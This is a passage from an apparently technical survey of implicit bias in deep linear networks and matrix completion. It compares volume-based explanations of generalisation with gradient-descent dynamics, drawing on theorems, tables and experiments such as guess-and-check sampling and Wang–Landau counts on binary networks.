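| 100 | 0.1 | 1.02, 0.98 | 1.29, 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.02, 0.98 | 1.95, 0.046 |
| Infinite | any | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

For any finite $m$ and any depth of at least 3, Shin and Yun prove that the result approaches rank 1 as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, although its second singular value stays positive for any fixed positive $\alpha$. Their theorem therefore settles Menon's problem for these starts in the limit of small $\alpha$. They also prove the same limit for wider matrices with equal observed blocks along the diagonal. In simulations, the preference for low rank persisted with unequal diagonal entries, noisy observations and other optimisers such as Adam.

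### Why depth 2 is different in Problem A

At depth 2, $X_{11}$ depends only on the first row of $W_2$ and the first column of $W_1$, and $X_{22}$ depends only on the second row and column, so the two pairs train independently. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024), by Bai, Zhao and Zhang, gives the general rule for two layers. Their graph has an edge between row $i$ and column $j$ for each known entry $(i,j)$. If the graph is disconnected, training splits into independent systems. They prove that if it is connected, training from tiny initial weights leads to low rank under some further conditions. With three layers, all known entries share the middle layer. Shin and Yun show that Gaussian initial weights then couple the entries with probability one, whichever entries are known.

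When a depth-2 network starts with tiny independent Gaussian weights, we can find the whole distribution of outcomes. Let $a_i$ be row $i$ of $W_2$, written as a column, and $b_i$ column $i$ of $W_1$. Gradient flow lengthens $a_i+b_i$ without turning it and shrinks $a_i-b_i$, so $a_i$ and $b_i$ both end close to the unit vector in the starting direction of $a_i+b_i$. The unknown entries become $x=\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between two independent random directions. About 29% of runs end with $|x|>0.9$, and the distribution does not shift towards rank 1 as the initial weights shrink.

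This distribution has density $1/(\pi\sqrt{1-x^2})$. Gaussian weights of tiny variance gave the same distribution over these fits, and the end-to-end density on the segment is proportional to it. The agreement with Gaussian weighting follows from symmetry, because random weights that fit the data also have $a_i\approx b_i$ close to a unit vector, and every direction is equally likely in both cases. The argument fails at depth 3, where the two known entries affect each other's training.

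A second experiment by Shin and Yun changes the starting weights but keeps the data and architecture fixed. A two-layer network is first trained on the diagonal entries alone, starting from a multiple of the identity, and ends at $X=I$. It is then trained with the additional entry $X_{12}=0.1$. The only rank-1 completion has $X_{21}=10$. Their theorem shows that $X_{21}$ instead becomes negative, and that the stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square) ends at 1.45 or more. The volumes cannot explain this result, because the volume at each $X$ is the same as for a network trained from scratch.

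### Problem B: a missing entry that grows without limit

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, constructed the completion problem whose perfect fits are

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}w&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

with $w$ unknown. Every fit has determinant $-1$ and therefore rank 2. But the singular values satisfy $\sigma_1\sigma_2=1$ and $\sigma_1+\sigma_2=\sqrt{w^2+4}$, so the smaller one tends to zero as $|w|$ grows. The effective rank approaches 1 while every norm of $X$ tends to infinity.

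Their theorem covers balanced gradient flow at any depth of 2 or more. If $\det X$ is positive at the start, every norm of $X$ is at least a constant times $1/\sqrt E$, minus another constant, where $E$ is the loss. So $|w|$ tends to infinity if the loss tends to zero. The distance from $X$ to the nearest rank-1 matrix is at most $3\sqrt2\,\sqrt E$.

The proof relies on the sign of the determinant. Balanced training keeps an invertible $X$ invertible at every finite time, so the determinant stays positive. Hence

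$$X_{11}X_{22}>X_{12}X_{21} .$$

As training fits the data, the right side approaches 1 and $X_{22}$ approaches 0, which forces $|X_{11}|$ to grow. When the loss is $10^{-4}$, $|X_{11}|$ must exceed 68. Every perfect fit has a determinant of the opposite sign to that of $X$, so $X$ can approach the perfect fits only as $|X_{11}|$ grows without bound.

For common symmetric random starts, the determinant is positive with probability one half, however small the weights are. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss tends to zero at depth 2 when $X$ starts at $\alpha I$ with $0<\alpha\le1$. In this case the training equation gives $w\approx(6t)^{1/3}$ at late times $t$, so $w$ grows slowly, reaching 10 after about 170 units of time and 100 after about 170,000. In their experiments, the missing entry also grew with unbalanced starts, and the effect was much stronger at depth 3 than at depth 2.

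The result is robust to small changes in the data. If the known zero becomes 0.1, gradient descent that starts with a positive determinant and reaches zero loss must end with $w\ge10$, where $w=10$ gives the completion of rank 1. The norm is then finite but still much larger than necessary.

The theorem does not apply when the initial matrix has negative determinant, and training from some of these matrices leads to the smallest fit. Let $J$ be the matrix with $w=0$. If training starts from $X=\epsilon J$ with balanced weights, then at every depth $X$ remains a multiple of $J$ and training ends at $w=0$.

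At depth 2 the orbit length is $4\sqrt2\,\pi\,(w^2+4)^{1/4}$ and the end-to-end density is $\tfrac12(w^2+4)^{-1/2}$.

| Quantity at depth 2 | $w=0$ | $w=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 1, 1 | 10.1, 0.099 |
| Orbit length | 25.1 | 56.8 |
| End-to-end density | 0.25 | 0.049 |
| Nuclear norm | 2 | 10.2 |

Gaussian weighting favours $w=0$ because of the nuclear norm. With weight variance $\tau=0.1$, the factor $e^{-(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)/\tau}$ is about $4\times10^{35}$ times smaller at $w=10$ than at $w=0$. A very wide Gaussian favours $w=0$ only mildly. The entropy that Portilheiro and colleagues derived in that limit gives $w=10$ a relative weight of 0.38. The exponent of the near-solution volume is $\tfrac32$ for every $w$, so it does not distinguish between the fits.

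The orbit volume and the end-to-end density favour opposite ends of the line at every depth above 1. All the fits have the same determinant up to sign, and at fixed determinant the orbit volume is inversely proportional to $\sqrt\rho$.

### Which volume agrees with training

The next table shows, for both problems at depth 3, whether the volume is larger or smaller at the outcome of training than at each alternative, when the Gaussian weights have a small variance. The alternatives are the identity and the fits near rank 1 on the segment in Problem A, and $w=0$ and large $|w|$ in Problem B.

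| Problem and balanced start | Outcome | Orbit volume | End-to-end density | Gaussian-weighted volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Shin and Yun's family, finite $m$, $\alpha\to0$ | Near rank 1 | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| A, $\epsilon I$ | Identity | Larger | Smaller | Smaller |
| B, positive determinant, loss tending to 0 | $\lvert w\rvert\to\infty$ | Larger | Smaller | Smaller |
| B, $\epsilon J$ | $w=0$ | Smaller | Larger | Larger |

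Each volume agrees with training in two cases and disagrees in the other two. A defender of volume could set aside the starts $\epsilon I$ and $\epsilon J$ because they have probability zero. Even then, the end-to-end density agrees with training on Problem A but not from half of the random starts in Problem B, and the orbit volume agrees with training from that half but not on Problem A. The speeds of the singular values and the conserved sign of the determinant explain all four outcomes.

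The orbit volume's success with $\epsilon I$ also depends on restricting Problem A to the segment. On the full plane of fits, orbit volume grows without bound, so the minimiser in the small-noise conjecture does not exist.

### Restricting a density to the solutions

The $3\times3$ Monte Carlo experiment left open which volume to use on the set of fits, and this choice also matters in Problem B. To compare points on the line of fits, we have to surround the line with a thin band and let the band shrink, and the result depends on the band's shape.

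Suppose first that the band contains the matrices whose known entries are within $\delta$ of the data. The volume near each $w$ is then proportional to the density $\rho$, as in the table. Alternatively, the band could contain the matrices within a distance $\delta$ of the line in the metric $g^N$ itself. The volume near each $w$ is then proportional to the length of the line in that metric, which at depth 2 is

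$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2T}+\frac{2}{T^3}}\;dw,\qquad T=\sqrt{w^2+4} .$$

Between $w=0$ and $w=10$, the first measure falls by a factor of 5.1 and the second by a factor of 3.1. If we cut the line off at $|w|=1000$, the part with $|w|<10$ contains 33% of the volume by the first measure and 9% by the second.

Without a cutoff, both totals are infinite, and any bounded interval contains a negligible share. Predicting from the highest density would therefore give $w=0$, while predicting from the largest total volume would give large $|w|$, even though both use the same volume form. In Problem A at depth 2, by contrast, both kinds of band give a density proportional to $1/\sqrt{1-x^2}$ on the segment.

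## The argument that training finds solutions because they fill more volume

Supporters of the volume hypothesis make a broader claim than the conjecture about orbit entropy. It concerns neural networks of every kind, and they test it mainly by drawing random weights. As an explanation of why trained networks generalise, it has three premises:

1. There is a stated measure on the weights, such as a uniform distribution on a cube.
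2. Under that measure, most of the weights that fit the training data also predict new data well.
3. Training lands on solutions roughly in proportion to the measure.

If all three hold, training generalises because most solutions do, and the route that gradient descent takes matters little.

### The case for the hypothesis

Some solutions fit the training data but fail on new data. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used SGD to fit small networks to 11 training examples with a "poisoned" loss that also made the networks fail on five test examples. Ordinary SGD does not end at such solutions, which suggests either that SGD avoids them or that they are rare.

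If solutions that generalise poorly fill little volume, that would explain why the choice of optimiser seems to matter so little. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained an image network with 11 gradient methods and two that do not follow gradients. All 13 trained networks generalised far better than a linear model. They concluded that the geometry of the loss accounts for much of this good generalisation.

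Chiang and colleagues went further and replaced the optimiser with guess and check, drawing weights uniformly between −1 and 1, on two-class versions of standard image datasets. Guessing is practical only with few training examples. In that setting, guess and check and pattern search, which changes the weights without computing gradients, both had test accuracy comparable to that of SGD.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) offered a reason why good solutions might be common. Many weight settings compute the same function, and the number of settings varies by orders of magnitude between functions. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), the 2019 paper's evidence suggests that the probability that random weights compute a given function falls roughly exponentially with the length of the function's shortest description. If real data come from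 simple functions, random weights that fit the data should then often generalise.

Supporters defend the third premise with comparisons between SGD and random sampling. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) cites two such studies, the 2019 paper and later work by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021). Both found that SGD behaves much like uniform sampling from the weights that fit the data.

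### Why width hurts guess and check

In matrix factorisation, the second premise is precise enough to prove or refute. Guess and check draws random weight matrices until their product matches the known entries to within a tolerance, then uses the product's other entries as its predictions. Alexander and colleagues proved that these predictions get worse as the layers get wider, with or without a nonlinear activation. To their knowledge, this is the first canonical case in which guess and check is provably inferior to gradient descent.

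A $2\times2$ example with two Gaussian layers shows how width does the damage. Three entries are known, and the task is to find $z$ in

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&z\end{pmatrix}.$$

Assume the true matrix has rank 1, so $z=1$. Let the hidden layer have width $n$, and let the entries of $W_1$ and $W_2$ be independent standard normals. Write $a_i$ for row $i$ of $W_2$ and $b_j$ for column $j$ of $W_1$, and set $X_{ij} = a_i\cdot b_j/\sqrt n$, so each entry of $X$ has variance 1 at every width.

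Suppose that $a_1$ and $b_1$ already satisfy $a_1\cdot b_1=\sqrt n$, which makes $X_{11}=1$. The condition $X_{12}=1$ then fixes the component of $b_2$ along $a_1$ and leaves the rest of $b_2$ random. Similarly, $X_{21}=1$ fixes only the component of $a_2$ along $b_1$. The random parts average to zero, so the average prediction comes from the two fixed components:

$$\mathbb E[z\mid a_1,b_1]=\frac{n}{\|a_1\|^2\|b_1\|^2}=\cos^2\varphi ,$$

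where $\varphi$ is the angle between $a_1$ and $b_1$.

At width 1, $\cos^2\varphi$ is always 1, and guess and check gives the right answer. In a wide layer, two random vectors are almost perpendicular, and $\cos^2\varphi$ is about $1/n$. With $n=100$, the predictions average about 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 1. As the width grows, $z$ approaches a standard normal variable independent of the data. Its mean squared error tends to 2, whereas predicting 0 for the missing entry gives an error of 1.

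Larger matrices behave the same way, because the entries of the product become independent Gaussians when the network is very wide. The known entries then carry no information about the others, whatever the rank of the true matrix.

Gradient descent from tiny weights avoids this. The three known entries connect both rows and both columns, so if its other conditions also hold, the theorem of Bai, Zhao and Zhang implies that the learned matrix approaches rank 1. All the vectors $a_i$ and $b_j$ then become nearly parallel, and $z$ approaches 1.

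### The result depends on the measure

The failure of guess and check in wide networks also depends on the scale of the random weights. If $X=W_2W_1/n$, typical entries are about $1/\sqrt n$, much smaller than the data. Random vectors can then produce an entry of 1 only if they partly align, which moves the prediction towards rank 1.

The density for this scaling is $e^{-n\sum_iI(\sigma_i)}$, so as $n$ grows, $z$ concentrates at the value that minimises $I(\sigma_1)+I(\sigma_2)$. The next table gives the limiting value of $z$ for this scaling and two others.

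| Scaling of the product | Predicted $z$ as $n\to\infty$ |
|---|---|
| $W_2W_1/\sqrt n$ | Random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 |
| $W_2W_1/n$ | 0.28 |
| $W_2W_1/(10n)$ | 0.71 |

If the weights are smaller still, $z$ approaches 1, the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. A supporter could make the hypothesis fit this example by choosing a narrow enough distribution. But then the penalty on large weights selects the solution, and the supporter would have to explain why that distribution is the relevant one.

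Classification is less sensitive to scale. In a network without biases that uses ReLU (which sets negative entries to zero), multiplying any layer by a positive number leaves the predicted class unchanged, so Gaussian weights of any variance give the same result. The shape of the distribution can still matter, and so can the setup of the SGD runs used for comparison. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argue that proper initialisation and loss normalisation explain why guessing matched SGD in the results Chiang and colleagues reported.

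### Why depth helps guess and check

Alexander and colleagues also proved that guess and check generalises better as the network gets deeper, and their experiments confirmed the contrast between width and depth. The theorem fits the fact that products of many Gaussian matrices tend towards low rank.

In the $2\times2$ example, the determinant of $X$ is $z-1$, so the prediction error equals the absolute value of the determinant. If every layer is $2\times2$ and its weights have standard deviation 0.94, typical products neither grow nor shrink with depth, and each extra layer typically halves the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger. A nearly rank-1 product with three entries close to 1 has $\sigma_1\approx2$, and the typical error at depth $N$ is roughly $2^{-N}$. This is about 0.001 at depth 10, although single draws vary widely.

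Depth helps here only because the true matrix has rank 1. If the true value were $z=-1$, the matrix's singular values would be equal, and the same deep network would be off by almost exactly 2 on nearly every draw.

Pakman and colleagues have a general objection to the second premise, which is that whether a solution generalises depends on the data it is later applied to, and not only on the training set. They write that volume, as a basic explanation, is "either tautological or ill-defined". They prefer to start from simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to compute simple functions, and to treat large volumes of good solutions as a consequence. The objection is much weaker once the measure and the kind of target are fixed in advance. Alexander and colleagues' theorems show that the premise can then be true for one architecture and false for another.

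### Enough data can make most solutions good

For classification without label errors, a short argument shows when the second premise must hold. Suppose that random weights compute the target function exactly with probability $p$. A function with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. On average, the bad functions that survive the training data therefore have a total probability of at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$, while the target function always survives. The chance that guess and check returns a bad function is at most

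$$\frac{e^{-\varepsilon n}}{p}.$$

If $p=10^{-30}$ and $\varepsilon$ is 5%, then 1,500 examples reduce this chance to 0.3%. The bound contains $p$ but not the number of weights. Pakman and colleagues describe versions of this argument by Berchenko (2024) and by Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024). Buzaglo and colleagues assume that a narrow "teacher" network generates the labels and that the weights take finitely many values. The number of examples needed then does not depend explicitly on the size of the learning network.

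With real-valued weights, the argument needs a tolerance. The probability $p$ then becomes the volume of near-solutions around the target, and $-\log p$ grows like the learning coefficient times the logarithm of one over the tolerance. The bound also assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. It therefore gives no guarantee for the missing entries in matrix completion when the known positions are fixed, because the training data never include those entries.

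Yoshida and colleagues prove a different kind of threshold, beyond which a randomly chosen exact fit has zero error with probability one. They also assume a noiseless teacher, and they require the inputs to come from a continuous distribution. Let $D$ be the dimension of weight space and $D_0$ the dimension of the set of weights that reproduce the teacher. Each training example generally removes one dimension from the set of other weights that fit. After

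$$D-D_0+1$$

examples, that set has a lower dimension than the set of correct weights, so a random draw from all the fits almost surely misses it.

For deep linear networks, Yoshida and colleagues reduce this threshold to the number of weights and biases in the teacher, plus one, however large the student is. They tested this by guess and check on networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers, collecting 1,000 draws with a training loss below 0.01 at each sample size. The test losses were consistent with the bound.

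Ordinary linear algebra gives a stronger result in this case, because $m+1$ generic noiseless examples fully determine a linear map with biases and $m$ inputs. For example, a teacher with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of width 2 and 3 outputs has 31 parameters, so the theorem requires 32 examples, but 11 already determine the map. Every exact fit is then correct, whether it comes from guessing, gradient descent or any other method, so volume isn't needed to explain why. Questions about implicit bias arise only with fewer examples.

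The theorem is more informative for nonlinear networks, because no such shortcut exists for them. The threshold for these networks grows only linearly with the student's width, while the number of weights grows quadratically.

### Counting binary networks by accuracy

Tests in nonlinear networks reached opposite conclusions. Pakman and colleagues recount that Peleg and Hein used guess and check on two-class problems with at most 32 training examples and found that it generalised worse than SGD. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used much more data and estimated the volume of weights at each level of training loss and test performance with a method from molecular dynamics. In many of their models, the weights in most of the low-loss volume performed about as well as those found by carefully tuned SGD, or better. In one of their examples, the advantage disappeared when the network was wide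 enough.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict, and they studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Their networks classify images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST) into ten classes. Every weight is either $1$ or $-1$, so volume is a count of weight settings. The base network has 75,958 weights, one convolutional layer and a hidden layer of 64 units. A deeper version has a second convolutional layer, and a wider one has 128 hidden units.

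Guess and check is impossible at this scale, because a classifier that assigned the ten classes at random would label all 600 images correctly once in $10^{600}$ tries. Pakman and colleagues used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, which builds up an estimate $g(A,Q)$ of the number of weight settings that classify $A$ training images correctly and have test accuracy $Q$.

The algorithm takes a random walk through the weight settings. Each step proposes flipping a few weights, typically 3 to 9, which changes the accuracies to $A'$ and $Q'$. The walk accepts the proposal with probability

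$$\min\!\Big(1,\frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\Big).$$

The algorithm always accepts a move to a rarer combination of accuracies. If the new combination is 1,000 times as common as the current one, it accepts only one such proposal in 1,000. After every step, it multiplies its estimate for the current combination by a factor $f$, which makes the walk less likely to return there. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, the algorithm replaces $f$ with its square root and restarts the count of visits. The factor starts at $e$, and the run stops after 17 reductions, when $\ln f = 2^{-17}$.

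The "Replica Exchange" version gives each of several walkers a range of accuracies, and the walkers sometimes swap weight settings where their ranges overlap. Pakman and colleagues used four or six walkers, each on its own graphics processor. The runs covered only the six highest training scores and a band of test accuracies around the most common one. Even so, the longest took 645 hours.

The next table gives the base network's test accuracies in per cent. For random sampling, it gives the most common accuracy among the weight settings that fit all the training images. Gradient descent uses all the training images at each step, while SGD uses small batches.

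| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Averaged over both datasets and all three networks, gradient descent's lead over random sampling fell from 27 percentage points with 30 images to 14 with 300 and 11 with 600. SGD's lead fell from 23 points to 10 and then 8. All 12 individual leads were smaller at 600 images than at 30, although four grew between 300 and 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient learning generally diminishes as the training set grows, which would reconcile the earlier experiments.

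The trend is real, but it does not show that gradient descent's advantage disappears. With 600 images, gradient descent still led by at least 5.4 points. On MNIST, its relative advantage grew. Random sampling in the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, partly because gradient descent did no better with 600 images than with 300.

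The density curves also narrowed as the training set grew. A lead of any fixed size is less probable under a narrower curve, so a shrinking lead does not necessarily mean that trained networks are becoming more typical. Even with 600 images, gradient descent in Pakman and colleagues' experiments reached solutions whose accuracy was well above the most common value.

The effects of width and depth do not match the matrix theorems. Doubling the hidden layer's width raised the accuracy of random sampling by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five of the six comparisons and lowered it by 0.1 in the other. The extra convolutional layer helped in three comparisons and hurt in three. Peleg and Hein had found that width improved SGD but not guess and check, and that depth had a negative effect overall. These results do not contradict the theorems, because the networks are nonlinear, classify images, and have widths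 far from the infinite limit, but they show that the theorems are not a reliable guide to ordinary classifiers.

### Does training sample by volume?

Similar test accuracies do not establish the third premise, because two methods can make equally many mistakes with different solutions. A one-layer linear model with output $\theta\cdot x$, $D$ weights and $P<D$ noiseless training examples illustrates what the premise requires. Gradient descent changes $\theta$ only within the span of the inputs and leaves the rest of $\theta$ at its initial value.

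If the starting weights are standard normal, the final weights therefore have exactly the distribution of standard normal weights conditioned on fitting the data. In this case training samples by volume. If training starts at zero, it always reaches the shortest fit, $\theta_*$.

Training from the zero start predicts better. Suppose the true weights are also standard normal, with $D=100$ and $P=60$. On a new standard normal input, the average squared error is 40 from the zero start and 80 from the random start. The random start leaves noise in 40 directions, and this noise adds as much error as the missing information does.

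Something similar happens in the wide two-layer network. Put $X=W_2W_1/\sqrt n$ and start from standard normal weights. The chain rule gives

$$\dot X=-\frac1n\Big(E'(X)\,W_1^TW_1+W_2W_2^T\,E'(X)\Big).$$

In the limit of large $n$, $W_1^TW_1/n$ and $W_2W_2^T/n$ approach the identity and barely change during training, so $\dot X=-2E'(X)$. The known entries move to their correct values, and the unknown entries keep their initial values, which are independent standard normal numbers.

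Guess and check gives the same distribution. In the wide limit, the third premise holds for matrix completion but the second fails, so neither method recovers the missing entries. Gradient descent recovers them when it starts from tiny weights, but then it no longer samples from the standard normal distribution. The argument by Mingard and colleagues also relies on wide networks. Pakman and colleagues note that its approximations assume infinite width and do not directly apply to practical networks.

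A supporter can reply that the premise need not hold exactly. If bad solutions occupied only one part in $10^{100}$ of the volume, training could favour them by a factor of $10^{90}$ and still almost never find one. This is a good defence when good solutions dominate the volume that heavily. It does not help in the diagonal completion problem, where low-rank fits occupy a tiny share of the near-solution volume, yet training from small weights finds them.

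### Which volume the experiments measure

Some related studies measure the volume of a single basin, a low-loss region around one solution. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) report earlier experiments in which solutions trained on partly wrong labels had much smaller basins than ordinary solutions. They also argue that when the training set is small, training finds the solution with the largest basin in that dataset's loss landscape, and they present such solutions as counterexamples to the view that wide, flat minima generalise well. For small training sets, volume might therefore predict where training ends without explaining good generalisation.

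The volume hypothesis is about the total volume of all good solutions, which can be large even if each good basin is small. Measuring individual basins therefore does not show whether the second premise is true. The next table compares the sampling tests with the four volumes defined for deep linear networks.

| Test | What it samples or counts | Closest of the four volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Uniform weights in a cube that classify the training set correctly | Near-solution volume |
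| Peleg and Hein | Random weights that classify up to 32 examples correctly | Near-solution volume |
| Yang and colleagues | Weights at each level of training loss and test performance | Near-solution volume |
| Pakman and colleagues | Binary weight settings with given training and test accuracy | A discrete version of near-solution volume |
| Yoshida and colleagues, linear networks | Random weights with training loss below 0.01 | Near-solution volume |
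| Guess and check with Gaussian layers | Products that match the known entries | Gaussian-weighted volume, restricted to the fits |

Random weights are almost never balanced, so these tests count the whole fibre or a band around it, and none of them measures the end-to-end volume or the volume of the balanced orbit. Even for Gaussian weights of small variance, the orbit volume is one of several factors in the density of $X$, so success in such a test is only indirect evidence for orbit entropy.

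In the problem where the three known entries are all 1, orbit entropy even favors wrong completions over the correct one, $z=1$. For $z\le1$, the nuclear norm is $\sqrt{(z-1)^2+4}$, and the depth-2 orbit length is proportional to its square root. The length falls from 26.6 at $z=0$ to 25.1 as $z$ approaches 1, and grows without limit as $z$ tends to $-\infty$. At depth 3, the orbit volume also falls by 14% as $z$ goes from 0 to 1. Deep guess and check finds the rank-1 completion even though the orbits near it are smaller.
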